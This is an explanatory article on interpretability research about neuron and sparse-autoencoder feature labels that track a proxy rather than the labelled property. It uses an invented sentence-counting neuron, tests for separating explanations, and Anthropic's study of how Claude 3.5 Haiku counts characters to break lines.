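# Neurons that track a proxy for what their label says

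## What a neuron's label claims

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, and much of it begins by labelling small parts of a network, such as neurons. A neuron is a unit of a hidden layer that outputs a single number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the input. Suppose a researcher collects the twenty passages on which a neuron's activation is highest, and the peak always falls on a full stop. The natural label is "end of sentence". However, the neuron's activation at each full stop might equal the number of sentences completed so far. Such a neuron would also peak at full stops, so the twenty passages may not reveal that the label names the wrong quantity.

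Researchers were naming neurons before today's language models existed. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) traces the practice from image networks to recurrent text networks, and then to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In the recurrent networks, researchers reported units for line length, brackets, quotation marks and sentiment.

### The parts of a neuron

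*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer through its residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model keeps for every token position. Each layer updates this vector by adding to it, and has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier positions to the current one. The feedforward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then works on each position separately, and it contains the neurons.

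Each neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, as long as the residual stream itself. The model takes the dot product of w_in with the residual stream x at the current position, which comes out large when x points in much the same direction as w_in. A nonlinear function g turns that product into the activation. One common choice of g, the ReLU, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The model then multiplies the activation by a second vector, the neuron's output weights w_out, and adds the result to the residual stream:

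activation: n = g(x · w_in)

written back to the stream: n × w_out

The block's output is the sum of these terms over all its neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and another function converts the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a neuron contributes directly to a token's logit in proportion to its activation and to the match between w_out and that token's column of the unembedding matrix. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a match of 0.5 with "The" adds 1.5 to the logit of "The", ignoring the normalisation just before the unembedding. A neuron can also affect logits indirectly, when later layers use its output.

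This design causes some of the trouble with labels. Training fixes w_out, so later layers receive the same direction scaled by one number, whatever made the neuron fire. If the activation is 3, the neuron's output is the same whether the 3 marks the end of a sentence or stands for three sentences. The MLP also does not take input from other positions, so a running count of earlier sentences could reach the neuron only through attention. In a model that processes text from left to right, the words after a token cannot have affected the activation at that token, even if they fit the label well.

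Single neurons are worth examining because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately, which, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, encourages the network to align meaningful properties with individual neurons. Many neurons still respond to a mixture of things.

### Sparse autoencoder features

That mixture has led many researchers to label a different unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units, which researchers call features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The encoder converts the vector of neuron activations x into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero on any given input. The decoder then approximates x as a weighted sum of directions:

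x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total feature activation, which keeps the number of active features low. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the detailed analysis covers a set of 4,096.

A feature therefore has an input end and an output end, as a neuron does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder column that governs whether it fires and a decoder row that it writes back when it does. The training objective doesn't involve meaning, and Bricken and colleagues note that theirs doesn't use the feature's effect on the model's output either. Researchers name features after training by looking at the text on which they fire, which leaves the same room for error as it does with neurons.

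*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The comparison is a useful warning because a probe can predict the property from activations that have no causal connection to the model's output, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

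### Labels from top-activating examples

To label a neuron, a researcher usually runs the model over a large collection of text, records the neuron's activation at every token and keeps the passages with the highest values. A person or another language model reads these passages with the peak tokens marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. Some researchers then score the description automatically by how well it predicts activations on further text.

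An early, compact example appears in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which studied older recurrent translation and language models. For several neurons, the paper lists the ten words that activated each one most strongly. Nine of the ten words for neuron #1925 are names of months, but the sixth, between "October" and "April", is "presidential". The paper labels the neuron "Month", which is reasonable, but a one-word label discards evidence like "presidential", and the list doesn't show why that word activates the neuron.

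Sharkey and colleagues collect several objections to the method. Readers may find their own concepts in the passages whether or not the model uses them. The choice of text collection can change the label. Perhaps the most damaging objection is that top-activating examples often suggest a plausible description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space. If arbitrary directions also produce coherent lists, coherence is weak evidence that the researcher has found a real unit of the model's computation. Sharkey and colleagues trace many of these problems to the fact that the examples show a correlation between text and activation but don't establish its cause.

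### Three claims in one label

A researcher who labels a neuron "end of sentence" makes three claims. The first is that the neuron's activation is high at sentence endings in the text collection. The second is that sentence endings are the tracked quantity, meaning the property that the activation follows when correlated properties vary separately. The third is about the neuron's causal role, meaning what its activation changes in later computation and in the output. Many readers would take the label to mean, for instance, that the neuron helps the model begin a new sentence.

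Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between descriptions of what causes a component to activate and descriptions of what happens after it activates, and they prefer descriptions that cover both. Claims about when a neuron fires and what it tracks both concern causes, but they need different evidence. More ordinary text can confirm that a neuron fires at sentence endings, but it may never settle whether the neuron tracks the endings or a count of them, because one seldom changes without the other in ordinary text. Testing what the neuron tracks may require text written for that purpose.

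The division between causes and effects applies to SAE features. A feature can be a good sign that a text is about something but a poor means of making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature's direction would promote if one applied the unembedding matrix to it. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were significantly better for steering the model towards a concept, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

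Liu and Deng reached a compatible result from the model's weights alone. For each feature, they computed which input tokens its encoder column responds to and which output tokens its decoder row promotes, and checked whether either set formed a coherent cluster. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input clusters were common in the early layers, but their share was negligible after the first third of the network. Coherent output clusters were nearly absent in the early layers, but more than half of the features had one by the final layer. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the overall pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied them. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, the two measures gave similar profiles.

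Some features affect attention in ways that no list of passages would suggest. A feature's decoder row can alter what the next attention layer searches for from a given position, or how strongly later positions attend to that position. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features with such a role, then compared the effect of removing each one with the effect of removing a feature of similar size that fired at the same place. Among features that alter the search, removing the identified feature changed the targeted attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its partner, depending on the model, layer and setting. Among features that alter how strongly later positions attend, the ratio was 9 to 37. They tested each identified feature on the prompt that activated it most, so the results are better evidence about strong activations than about the weak ones common in ordinary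 text.

Even a label that describes effects has to specify what stays the same across contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features tied to a piece of information from features tied to a function. A feature for Paris may matter in the same way whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A feature tied to a function keeps that function while the information changes, so a label that names the information in its top examples would miss what is constant. Labels for behaviour are especially at risk of being wrong because they sound causal. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the effect implied by one such label, "AI self-disclaimer", failed a steering test.

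Bricken and colleagues set a demanding standard for a good set of features. Researchers should be able to interpret both when each feature is active, across diverse text that can include artificial examples, and what its downstream effects are. The two interpretations should agree.

### Four kinds of proxy

A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the property named in a neuron's label and that the neuron tracks instead. Proxies relate to the labelled property in different ways, and the relation determines what kind of text would distinguish the two.

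The sentence counter tracks a proxy computed from the labelled property. The count rises only when a sentence ends, so the proxy and the labelled property agree wherever the count changes. A researcher can separate them only by comparing sentence endings that have different numbers of sentences before them.

A *surface cue* is a word or mark that usually signals the property. Dalvi and colleagues labelled neuron #1960 "Negation", and its top ten words include "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither". This list is equally consistent with a neuron that tracks negation and one that tracks a handful of negative words. "No doubt she replied" contains one of these words but affirms the reply, while "she failed to reply" denies it without using any of them. Testing the neuron on these two sentences would do more to distinguish the two explanations than testing it on another hundred examples of "not".

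Other proxies *share a cause* with the labelled property. Where a writer ends a sentence determines both which word comes last and how far through the sentence every other word is. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a word was at the beginning, middle or end of its sentence, then examined the neuron the classifier relied on most, #1903. Its activation was strongly negative at the start of the sentence, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. (Neurons in this recurrent model can take negative values, and its encoder processes the sentence in both directions, so information about the end is available early.) Someone who saw only the highest activations would find the last words of sentences and might well label the neuron "end of sentence", even though its activation tracks position throughout the sentence. Position is a common enough influence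 that *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported how much of the variation in its top-ranked neurons' activations was explained by position and how much by the identity of the token.

Some properties *merely co-occur* in the researcher's data. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) examined a unit in a language model that corresponds to the word "race". A corpus search for passages that activate the unit returned only ones about horse racing. When the researchers used optimisation to construct five-word inputs that maximise the unit's activation, words about motorbike racing also appeared. A label based on the corpus search alone would therefore have been too narrow.

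### Proxies and polysemanticity

A neuron that tracks a proxy has one consistent meaning, but its label names something else. This differs from a polysemantic neuron, which has several unrelated meanings, so any single label is incomplete. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

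One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also show that mixing properties in one neuron can reduce a model's loss even without superposition. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron that mixes A with B.

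In practice, a proxy can be hard to distinguish from a mixture. The paper on the "race" unit counts horse racing and motorbike racing as two concepts that activate one neuron. The unit could equally be tracking one broader concept, racing. The obvious check is whether cycling and running races activate it too.

SAEs aim to separate mixed meanings, and the better they do this, the easier labels are to write. But they don't protect against proxies in the same way. If sentence endings and sentence counts rise together in the training text, a feature that fires only at full stops may still encode a sentence count, and its top examples will look cleaner than those of a polysemantic neuron.

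### Ablation, interchange and steering

Evidence about a causal role comes from changing an activation while the model runs. Researchers use three main interventions.

In an **ablation**, a researcher replaces an activation with zero, its average or a value from another input, and measures how much worse the model performs. Dalvi and colleagues set the 50 highest-ranked neurons of a translation model, about 2.5 per cent of the total, to zero. The model's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, fell by 15 to 20 points. It fell by half a point when they did the same to the 50 lowest-ranked neurons.

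An **interchange intervention**, or activation patching, runs the model on one input with an activation copied from its run on another. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" shows which activations matter for answering "Rome" or "Paris". It cannot show what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

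In **steering**, a researcher adds a chosen amount of a neuron's or feature's direction to the model's activations and observes how the output changes. One way to steer with an SAE feature, used in *Steering LLMs?*, is to hold the feature's activation at a chosen value throughout the run.

Researchers often describe the results with two terms from logic. They call a neuron *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour, and *sufficient* if activating it produces the behaviour on inputs that would not otherwise lead to it. Both terms apply only relative to the inputs tested and assume that the rest of the model is working. Neither property implies the other. If two neurons write the same direction to the residual stream, removing one may change very little, although either could produce the effect alone. Dalvi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they controlled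 whether a system wrote in the present or the past by manipulating neurons for verb tense. This is evidence that the neurons are sufficient, but it doesn't show whether they are necessary.

Ablation and steering also change the activation directly, regardless of what in the text produced it. A neuron could be both necessary and sufficient for the model to start a new sentence after a full stop, even if its activation tracked the number of earlier sentences.

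## A worked example: detecting sentence endings or counting sentences

There seems to be no published case of a single neuron that counts sentences, so the neuron in this section is invented. Language models do represent other counts. For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes families of features that together represent the number of characters in a line. The invented neuron is simpler and follows an exact rule, so we can calculate how well a wrong label would score and which tests would show that it is wrong.

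Let e_t be 1 if token t ends a sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Let c_t be the number of sentences that have ended by token t, including one that ends at t itself. The neuron's activation is the product of the two:

a_t = e_t × c_t

The activation is therefore 1 at the first sentence ending, 2 at the second, and so on, with 0 at every other token. One ordinary neuron could compute this if the residual stream already contained both c_t and e_t. For example, ReLU(c_t + 100e_t − 100) gives the right answer in any text of up to 100 sentences. At the eighth ending, it equals 8 + 100 − 100 = 8. In the middle of the next sentence, the sum is 8 − 100 = −92, which the ReLU replaces with zero.

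### How well the wrong label scores

Suppose a text has eight sentences of ten tokens each, and the last token of each sentence is a full stop. The neuron's activation is 1 at token 10, 2 at token 20, and so on up to 8 at token 80. A researcher labels the neuron "sentence ending" and treats any activation above 0.5 as firing. Precision, the share of firings that fall on a sentence ending, is 8 out of 8. Recall, the share of sentence endings at which the neuron fires, is also 8 out of 8.

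Correlation is a stricter measure because it takes the size of each activation into account. The eight activations add up to 36 and their squares add up to 204, so over the 80 tokens:

mean of e = 8/80 = 0.1

mean of a = 36/80 = 0.45

mean of e × a = 36/80 = 0.45

covariance = 0.45 − (0.1 × 0.45) = 0.405

standard deviation of e = √(0.1 − 0.1²) = 0.3

standard deviation of a = √(204/80 − 0.45²) ≈ 1.532

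correlation = 0.405 / (0.3 × 1.532) ≈ 0.88

A correlation of 0.88 means that the label accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in the activation. The other 22 per cent consists entirely of differences in activation between full stops, which reflect the sentence count. Longer texts lower the correlation only slightly. With ten-token sentences, it is 0.94 for a text of two sentences and never drops below 0.85, however many sentences the text has.

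The label "number of sentences so far" does much worse. The running count c_t has a correlation of only about 0.26 with the activation, because the count stays at 7 all through the eighth sentence while the neuron outputs 0 until the full stop. A researcher who chose between the two labels by correlation would pick "sentence ending". A label has to specify both when the neuron fires and how strongly to reach a correlation of 1. One that does is "fires at sentence endings, with an activation equal to the number of sentences completed". But "fires at sentence endings, in proportion to the position in the text" also reaches 1 on this text, because every full stop's position is ten times its count.

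Raising the threshold to 4.5 partly reveals the problem. Precision is still perfect, but recall falls to 4 out of 8, and the missed endings are always the first four. A researcher who looked only at recall might miss this pattern and conclude that the neuron just fails to detect half of all sentence endings.

### What the top examples hide

Researchers rarely see a neuron's activations over a whole text in order. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of many SAE features, lists the settings behind its displays, which for one Gemma feature are 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. If a researcher runs the model on each prompt separately, the invented neuron's count restarts every time, and a prompt of ten-token sentences has room for only twelve endings.

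The highest activations would therefore occur near the ends of prompts with many short sentences. They would all be about the same size, so the quantity that the neuron tracks would barely vary within the list. Someone reading these passages would see a full stop at every peak. They might also notice that the sentences were short, or that many passages were dialogue, and refine the label in the wrong direction.

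Cropping makes the count even harder to see. An excerpt that starts fifteen tokens before the eighth full stop also includes the seventh, where the activation is 7. If the display shades tokens in proportion to their activation, the seventh full stop will be 88 per cent as dark as the eighth, and few readers would think the difference meaningful. The first full stop, where the activation is 1, is outside the excerpt. Most of the evidence for the count is in weak activations early in each prompt, which a list of top examples leaves out.

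A quick first check is to plot the neuron's activation at every sentence ending in a few complete prompts. A rising line would show that "sentence ending" is an incomplete label, but not whether the neuron tracks the number of sentences so far or the position in the prompt.

### Passages that separate the explanations

To find out, a researcher needs passages in which one quantity changes while another stays fixed. The simplest comparison places the same sentence after one other sentence, then after seven. At the final full stop, a neuron that only detects endings has the same activation both times, while the activation of a neuron that counts sentences changes because the count goes from 2 to 8. However, the full stop has also moved from token 20 to token 80, so the activation of a neuron that tracks position would change too.

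The next comparison keeps the position fixed by dividing 80 tokens into either four long sentences or eight short ones, so that the last full stop is at token 80 in both passages. At that full stop, a neuron that tracks position gives equal activations, while one that counts sentences gives 4 and 8. If the sentences within each passage were equally long, the last one would have 20 tokens in one passage and 10 in the other, so a neuron that tracks the length of the sentence just finished would also respond differently. It is safer to end both passages with the same ten-token sentence and divide only the first 70 tokens, into three sentences or seven.

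Neither comparison is enough on its own, partly because of how attention works. An attention head computes a weighted average over earlier positions. If it weights them equally and reads e_t from each, the result is the *share* of tokens that ended a sentence, c_t / t, and the model would have to combine that share with the position to recover a count. A neuron that tracked the share would halve its activation when the number of sentences in 80 tokens fell from eight to four, as the counter does. The first comparison would distinguish the two, because the share is 0.1 both times and the neuron's activation would not change.

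Every sentence in the passages so far ends with a full stop, so a neuron that counts full stops would match one that counts sentences. This is plausible because *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani et al., 2025) found that models use separators in the text as shortcuts to track how many items they have seen. To tell the two apart, a researcher can turn some of the earlier sentences into questions, which removes full stops but keeps the same number of endings, or write "Dr." in a sentence or two, which adds full stops without adding endings. A decimal such as "3.5" may also work, but the researcher should first check how the model's tokeniser divides the number.

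The table gives the activation each kind of neuron would have at the last full stop. All of them fire at that token, and the position neuron outputs the token's position divided by ten.

| Passage | Ending detector | Sentence counter | Position neuron | Share neuron | Full-stop counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier sentence (last stop at token 20) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Seven earlier sentences (token 80) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 8 |
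| Three long earlier sentences (token 80) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Seven earlier sentences, four of them questions (token 80) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Seven earlier sentences, with "Dr." twice (token 80) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 10 |

The activation at "Dr." also distinguishes a full-stop neuron, which fires there, from an ending detector, which shouldn't. But the activation can't depend on the next word, so an ending detector that works well on most text might still fire at an unusual abbreviation without being a full-stop neuron. A real neuron's activations will also be noisier than the whole numbers in the table, so it helps to average over many passages on different subjects.

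Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), interpretability researchers at Anthropic, used similar reasoning in *Circuits Updates*. They found that when a model processes a text and its translation, the overlap between the two sets of active features grows with the length of the text. The model might build a richer representation as it processes more text, or the overlap might come from features unrelated to meaning, such as features for position in the text. They compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and the last sentences overlapped more. They then paired unrelated sentences, which would share position features but not meaning, and the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. This favours the richer representation, though the team presents the result as preliminary. The first and last sentences of a paragraph also tend to differ in content, so moving one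 fixed sentence, as in the table, gives a cleaner comparison.

### Removing the ending or only the count

Even if the passages confirm that the neuron tracks the number of sentences, its causal role is still unknown. If the model uses it as an ending signal, the neuron should raise the logits of words that open sentences, such as "The" or "However". If the model uses the count, the neuron might raise the logit of a paragraph break, since a paragraph is more likely to end after eight sentences than after two.

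Neuronpedia has real features with the first kind of profile. One feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is labelled "sentences or phrases ending with a full stop", and the tokens its direction most promotes include "Firstly", "Whereas", "Initially" and "However". Another feature, which one labeller describes as a detector of sentence endings, has promoted tokens that include "The", "It", "However" and "If". Both lists are consistent with a signal that a sentence has ended, but they come from comparing each feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary. They don't show how removing the feature would change the model's predictions.

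For the invented neuron, a researcher could run the model on the eight-sentence text and record the logits of capitalised openers and of a paragraph break at the second and eighth full stops. They would then set the neuron's activation to zero at one of those full stops, run the model again and compare the logits at that full stop between the two runs. Comparing the second full stop with the eighth could mislead them, because paragraph breaks may be more likely later in a text for reasons unrelated to this neuron.

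A neuron's direct effect on a logit is proportional to its activation, so the effect at the eighth full stop is four times the effect at the second. A larger effect at the eighth is therefore not evidence that the model uses the count. The neuron could just be raising the logits of sentence-starting tokens more than necessary, so which logits fall is more informative than how far they fall.

Zeroing the activation also removes two pieces of information: that a sentence has ended and how many have ended so far. A researcher can remove only the second by setting the neuron's activation at the eighth full stop to 2, the value it had at the second. The neuron still fires, but with the wrong count. If paragraph breaks become less likely while sentence openers hardly change, the model is using the count. If nothing changes, later layers may depend only on whether the neuron fires, or may not use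 it at all, and zeroing the activation can help distinguish these possibilities. If the count matters, setting the activation to 8 at the second full stop should make an early paragraph break more likely.

*Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes a unit in a character-by-character model that responds to complete words, including "it" inside "its" and "according" inside "accordingly". The same ambiguity arises here, since the unit could mark the end of a familiar string or predict that a space comes next. Its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the model's probability of a space across the training text, which counts against the second explanation. An ablation would have been a more direct test, since a unit can influence a prediction without correlating much with it over a whole text.

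### Counts that models track but don't use

Two recent studies show that a model can track a count but make little or no use of it. Both used linear probes to recover counts spread across the residual stream, rather than in single neurons.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave small language models a list of ten repetitions of "apple" and asked how many there were. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Yet a probe trained on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted the true number with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to the feedforward block of layer 14 out of 16. The model's leading answer was 12 before that block and 8 after it. Zeroing the block changed the model's answer, so the block helped cause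 the error. The two other models that failed on this list had a similar block at a similar relative depth.

However, the probe may have been tracking length instead of count. Venkatesh trained it on 13 prompts that contained between 3 and 15 copies of a word, and in prompts like these a higher count always means a longer list. This real experiment has the same problem as the example of the eight equal sentences.

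Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, separated count from length by placing target items among distractors, so that the number of targets could change while the total length stayed the same. In the six open models they examined, the count and the length were readable along nearly perpendicular directions. The models could therefore represent a count separately from position, at least on this task.

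Dai and Fan also changed the count directly. When they edited it at the last token of the prompt, where a probe could read it, the answer stayed the same at almost every site in every model. When they shifted it at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the six models and did not move in the other three. So even within one model, changing a count can affect the answer in one place but not in another. Likewise, if ablating the invented neuron at the full stops had no effect, the model might still be using a copy of the count stored elsewhere.

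### Neurons that track position

Position is the most realistic alternative to the sentence count, since researchers have found single units that track it. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) trained a recurrent network to reproduce the middle item of a sequence of 300, which it can do by counting inputs. The best of the network's 100 hidden units predicted the number of inputs so far with an R² of 0.919, and its activation looked like a counter up to the item that the network had to remember. The whole cell state reached 0.998, so even here no single unit held the exact count.

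*Neurons in Large Language Models* looked for position neurons in OPT, a family of transformers with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. The researchers recorded whether each feedforward neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions, using encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They then measured the mutual information between activity and position, meaning how much one reveals about the other:

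I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions, f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. If f_p is the same at every position, both logarithms are zero, so I is zero. The researchers counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05.

Some of these neurons were active if and only if the token's position fell within certain ranges, whatever the text. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model had ten such neurons with staggered ranges, and all ten were needed to cover every position. The strongest positional neurons also didn't seem to promote any meaningful set of words. A person who labelled one from its top examples could still give it a plausible label. For instance, the top examples for a neuron that fires only at the first few positions would be full of titles and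 opening phrases.

Precise positional neurons of this kind were common in the smaller OPT models and absent from the larger ones, which had neurons with looser preferences for early or late positions. The researchers also trained two small models, one without any explicit information about position. That model still developed positional neurons, though not the kind that switch on and off over successive ranges. All of these models used ReLU, so the results may not hold for models with other activation functions.

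The OPT test would miss the invented sentence counter. The test depends only on whether a neuron is active, and the counter is active at every sentence ending. If sentence endings are about equally common throughout a text, f_p is roughly constant and the mutual information is close to zero. All the information about the count is in the *size* of the activation, which the test discards, so a near-zero result would not justify ruling out position as an explanation.

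### Features with two labels

Neuronpedia has a real feature whose labels differ in the same way. The feature comes from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 34 of Google's Gemma-2-27B. Two language models labelled it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced "sentence beginnings after punctuation", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as a position detector whose activation grows in proportion to how far into the document a token appears.

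Neuronpedia lists no known activations for this feature, so the disagreement remains unresolved. However, the activation rate on its page suggests that neither label is right as it stands. The feature is active on 0.018 per cent of tokens, or about one in 5,600, which is about once in every 43 prompts of 128 tokens. A feature that rose steadily with position would be active on a large share of the tokens in every prompt. Sentence beginnings are also far too common. If the average sentence had 20 tokens, they would make up 5 per cent of the text, nearly 300 times the feature's rate. Each label might be partly right, for example if the feature fires at one rare kind of sentence opening and fires more strongly late in a document.

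The tokens the neuron promotes don't show whether it detects sentence endings or counts sentences. They include "And" and "So", which could open a sentence, but the two it promotes most strongly are lower-case "and" and "you".

Another feature on Neuronpedia has a similar pair of labels. One labeller called it "Instructions and explanations", while another described it as responding to how far into a segment of text a token appears. A third feature on the site is labelled a "positional counter" whose activation steadily increases through the text, but it is active on only 0.046 per cent of tokens, so the label cannot be literally true. Automatic labellers may fall back on position when a feature's strongest activations have no obvious subject in common. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found the opposite mistake in features that did follow position within a line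 but had plausible automatic labels that missed it.

The GPT-2 feature that promotes "Firstly" and "However" comes closest to the invented neuron. Besides "sentences or phrases ending with a full stop", it has a second label from another model, "multiple instances of sentence-ending punctuation". Taken literally, the first label describes a detector of sentence endings, and the second implies that earlier endings also affect the activation. But the second label may only reflect that the passages shown to the model contained several full stops, as most passages do. Neuronpedia lists no known activations for this feature either, but it reports that the feature fires on 0.688 per cent of tokens, or about one in 145, so it probably fires at only some sentence endings. A researcher would first have to find out which endings those are, then compare the activation at one of them when it follows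 one other sentence and when it follows seven.

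## Counting characters towards the end of a line

The sentence counter is invented, but real language models do use counts to predict endings. The best-studied case is line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line will end. That depends on how many characters are already in the line, and no token contains this number.

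### A cell that tracked position in a line

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) described an early unit of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code to predict text one character at a time, then coloured passages by the value of a single memory cell. One cell, which they described as a line length counter, started each line with a high value that fell slowly with every character until the next newline.

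Someone who saw only a list of top-activating examples might have labelled the cell "start of line", because its highest values all occur there. Karpathy and colleagues avoided this mistake by looking at whole passages, but they only plotted the cell's values and did not intervene on it.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) credits the earlier paper with finding cells that represent the length of the sentence, rather than the line. These are different quantities, because most lines in wrapped text end in the middle of a sentence. The 2017 paper also warns that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from plots of single cells.

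### One line with numbers

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model breaks lines. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The main example is a short prompt with a limit of 50 characters. Its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum".

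characters in the line so far = 42

characters remaining = 50 − 42 = 8

characters needed for a space and "aluminum" = 1 + 8 = 9

The word doesn't fit, so the correct next token is a newline. In a second version of the prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". That needs only four characters, so the line can continue.

The limit isn't in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters. Adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the writer started a new line. The limit could be anything from 49 to 52. If it is 52, "aluminum" would fit even with a full stop after it, so a newline is likely but not certain. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

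### From token lengths to a character count

Haiku receives each token as an identification number that doesn't include the token's length. But during training, the model learned a vector for each token that contains information about its length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters in the line.

The archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes one of these heads in detail. For about the first four tokens of a line, the head puts all its attention on the previous newline. While it does, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short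 and raises it if they are long.

The model therefore estimates the count from the number of tokens and their typical length rather than adding up characters exactly. Other heads do the same with different ranges. Five heads in the first layer together predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the feedforward blocks, so a search for a single counting neuron would miss most of the mechanism.

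### A count that lies on a curve

The model represents the character count along a curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe trained on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150, then looked for the directions in which the 150 averages varied most. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, which the paper calls a manifold.

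On a curve through six dimensions, the vectors for different counts can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. On a straight line with a fixed distance between neighbouring counts, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Giving every count its own direction would avoid this but require 150 directions.

The team also looked for the count in the features of a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but can cover several layers. Out of 10 million features, they found ten that respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap and widen as the count rises. Usually two features are active at once. At the word "called" in the example, the two active features had ranges of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The true count of 42 is just outside the second range, so these limits are approximate.

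The count determines how strongly one neuron fires in the invented sentence counter, but in Haiku it mainly determines *which* features fire. A single feature's activation would rise and then fall as the count increased, so testing only for a steady increase could miss the feature.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The model must compare the current character count with the width of earlier lines to detect that a line is nearly full. Haiku stores the width at newline tokens, where separate features represent the number of characters since the previous newline. Attention heads then compare the two. A head determines how much attention to give an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, a *query* from the current position and a *key* from the earlier one.

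This would not work well if both quantities lay along a straight line, because the dot product would grow with count × width. At a count of 42, it would be 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so the head would respond more strongly when the end of the line was further away.

A circle is enough to show how a curve solves the problem. Suppose each extra character moves the count 2.4° around a circle, so that 150 characters make a full turn. The head rotates the count forward by eight characters and compares it with the width:

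match = cos(2.4° × (width − count − 8))

At a count of 42 and a width of 50, the angle is zero and the match is 1, its maximum. At the same count and a width of 100, the angle is 120° and the match is −0.5. The head now responds when about eight characters remain, whatever the width.

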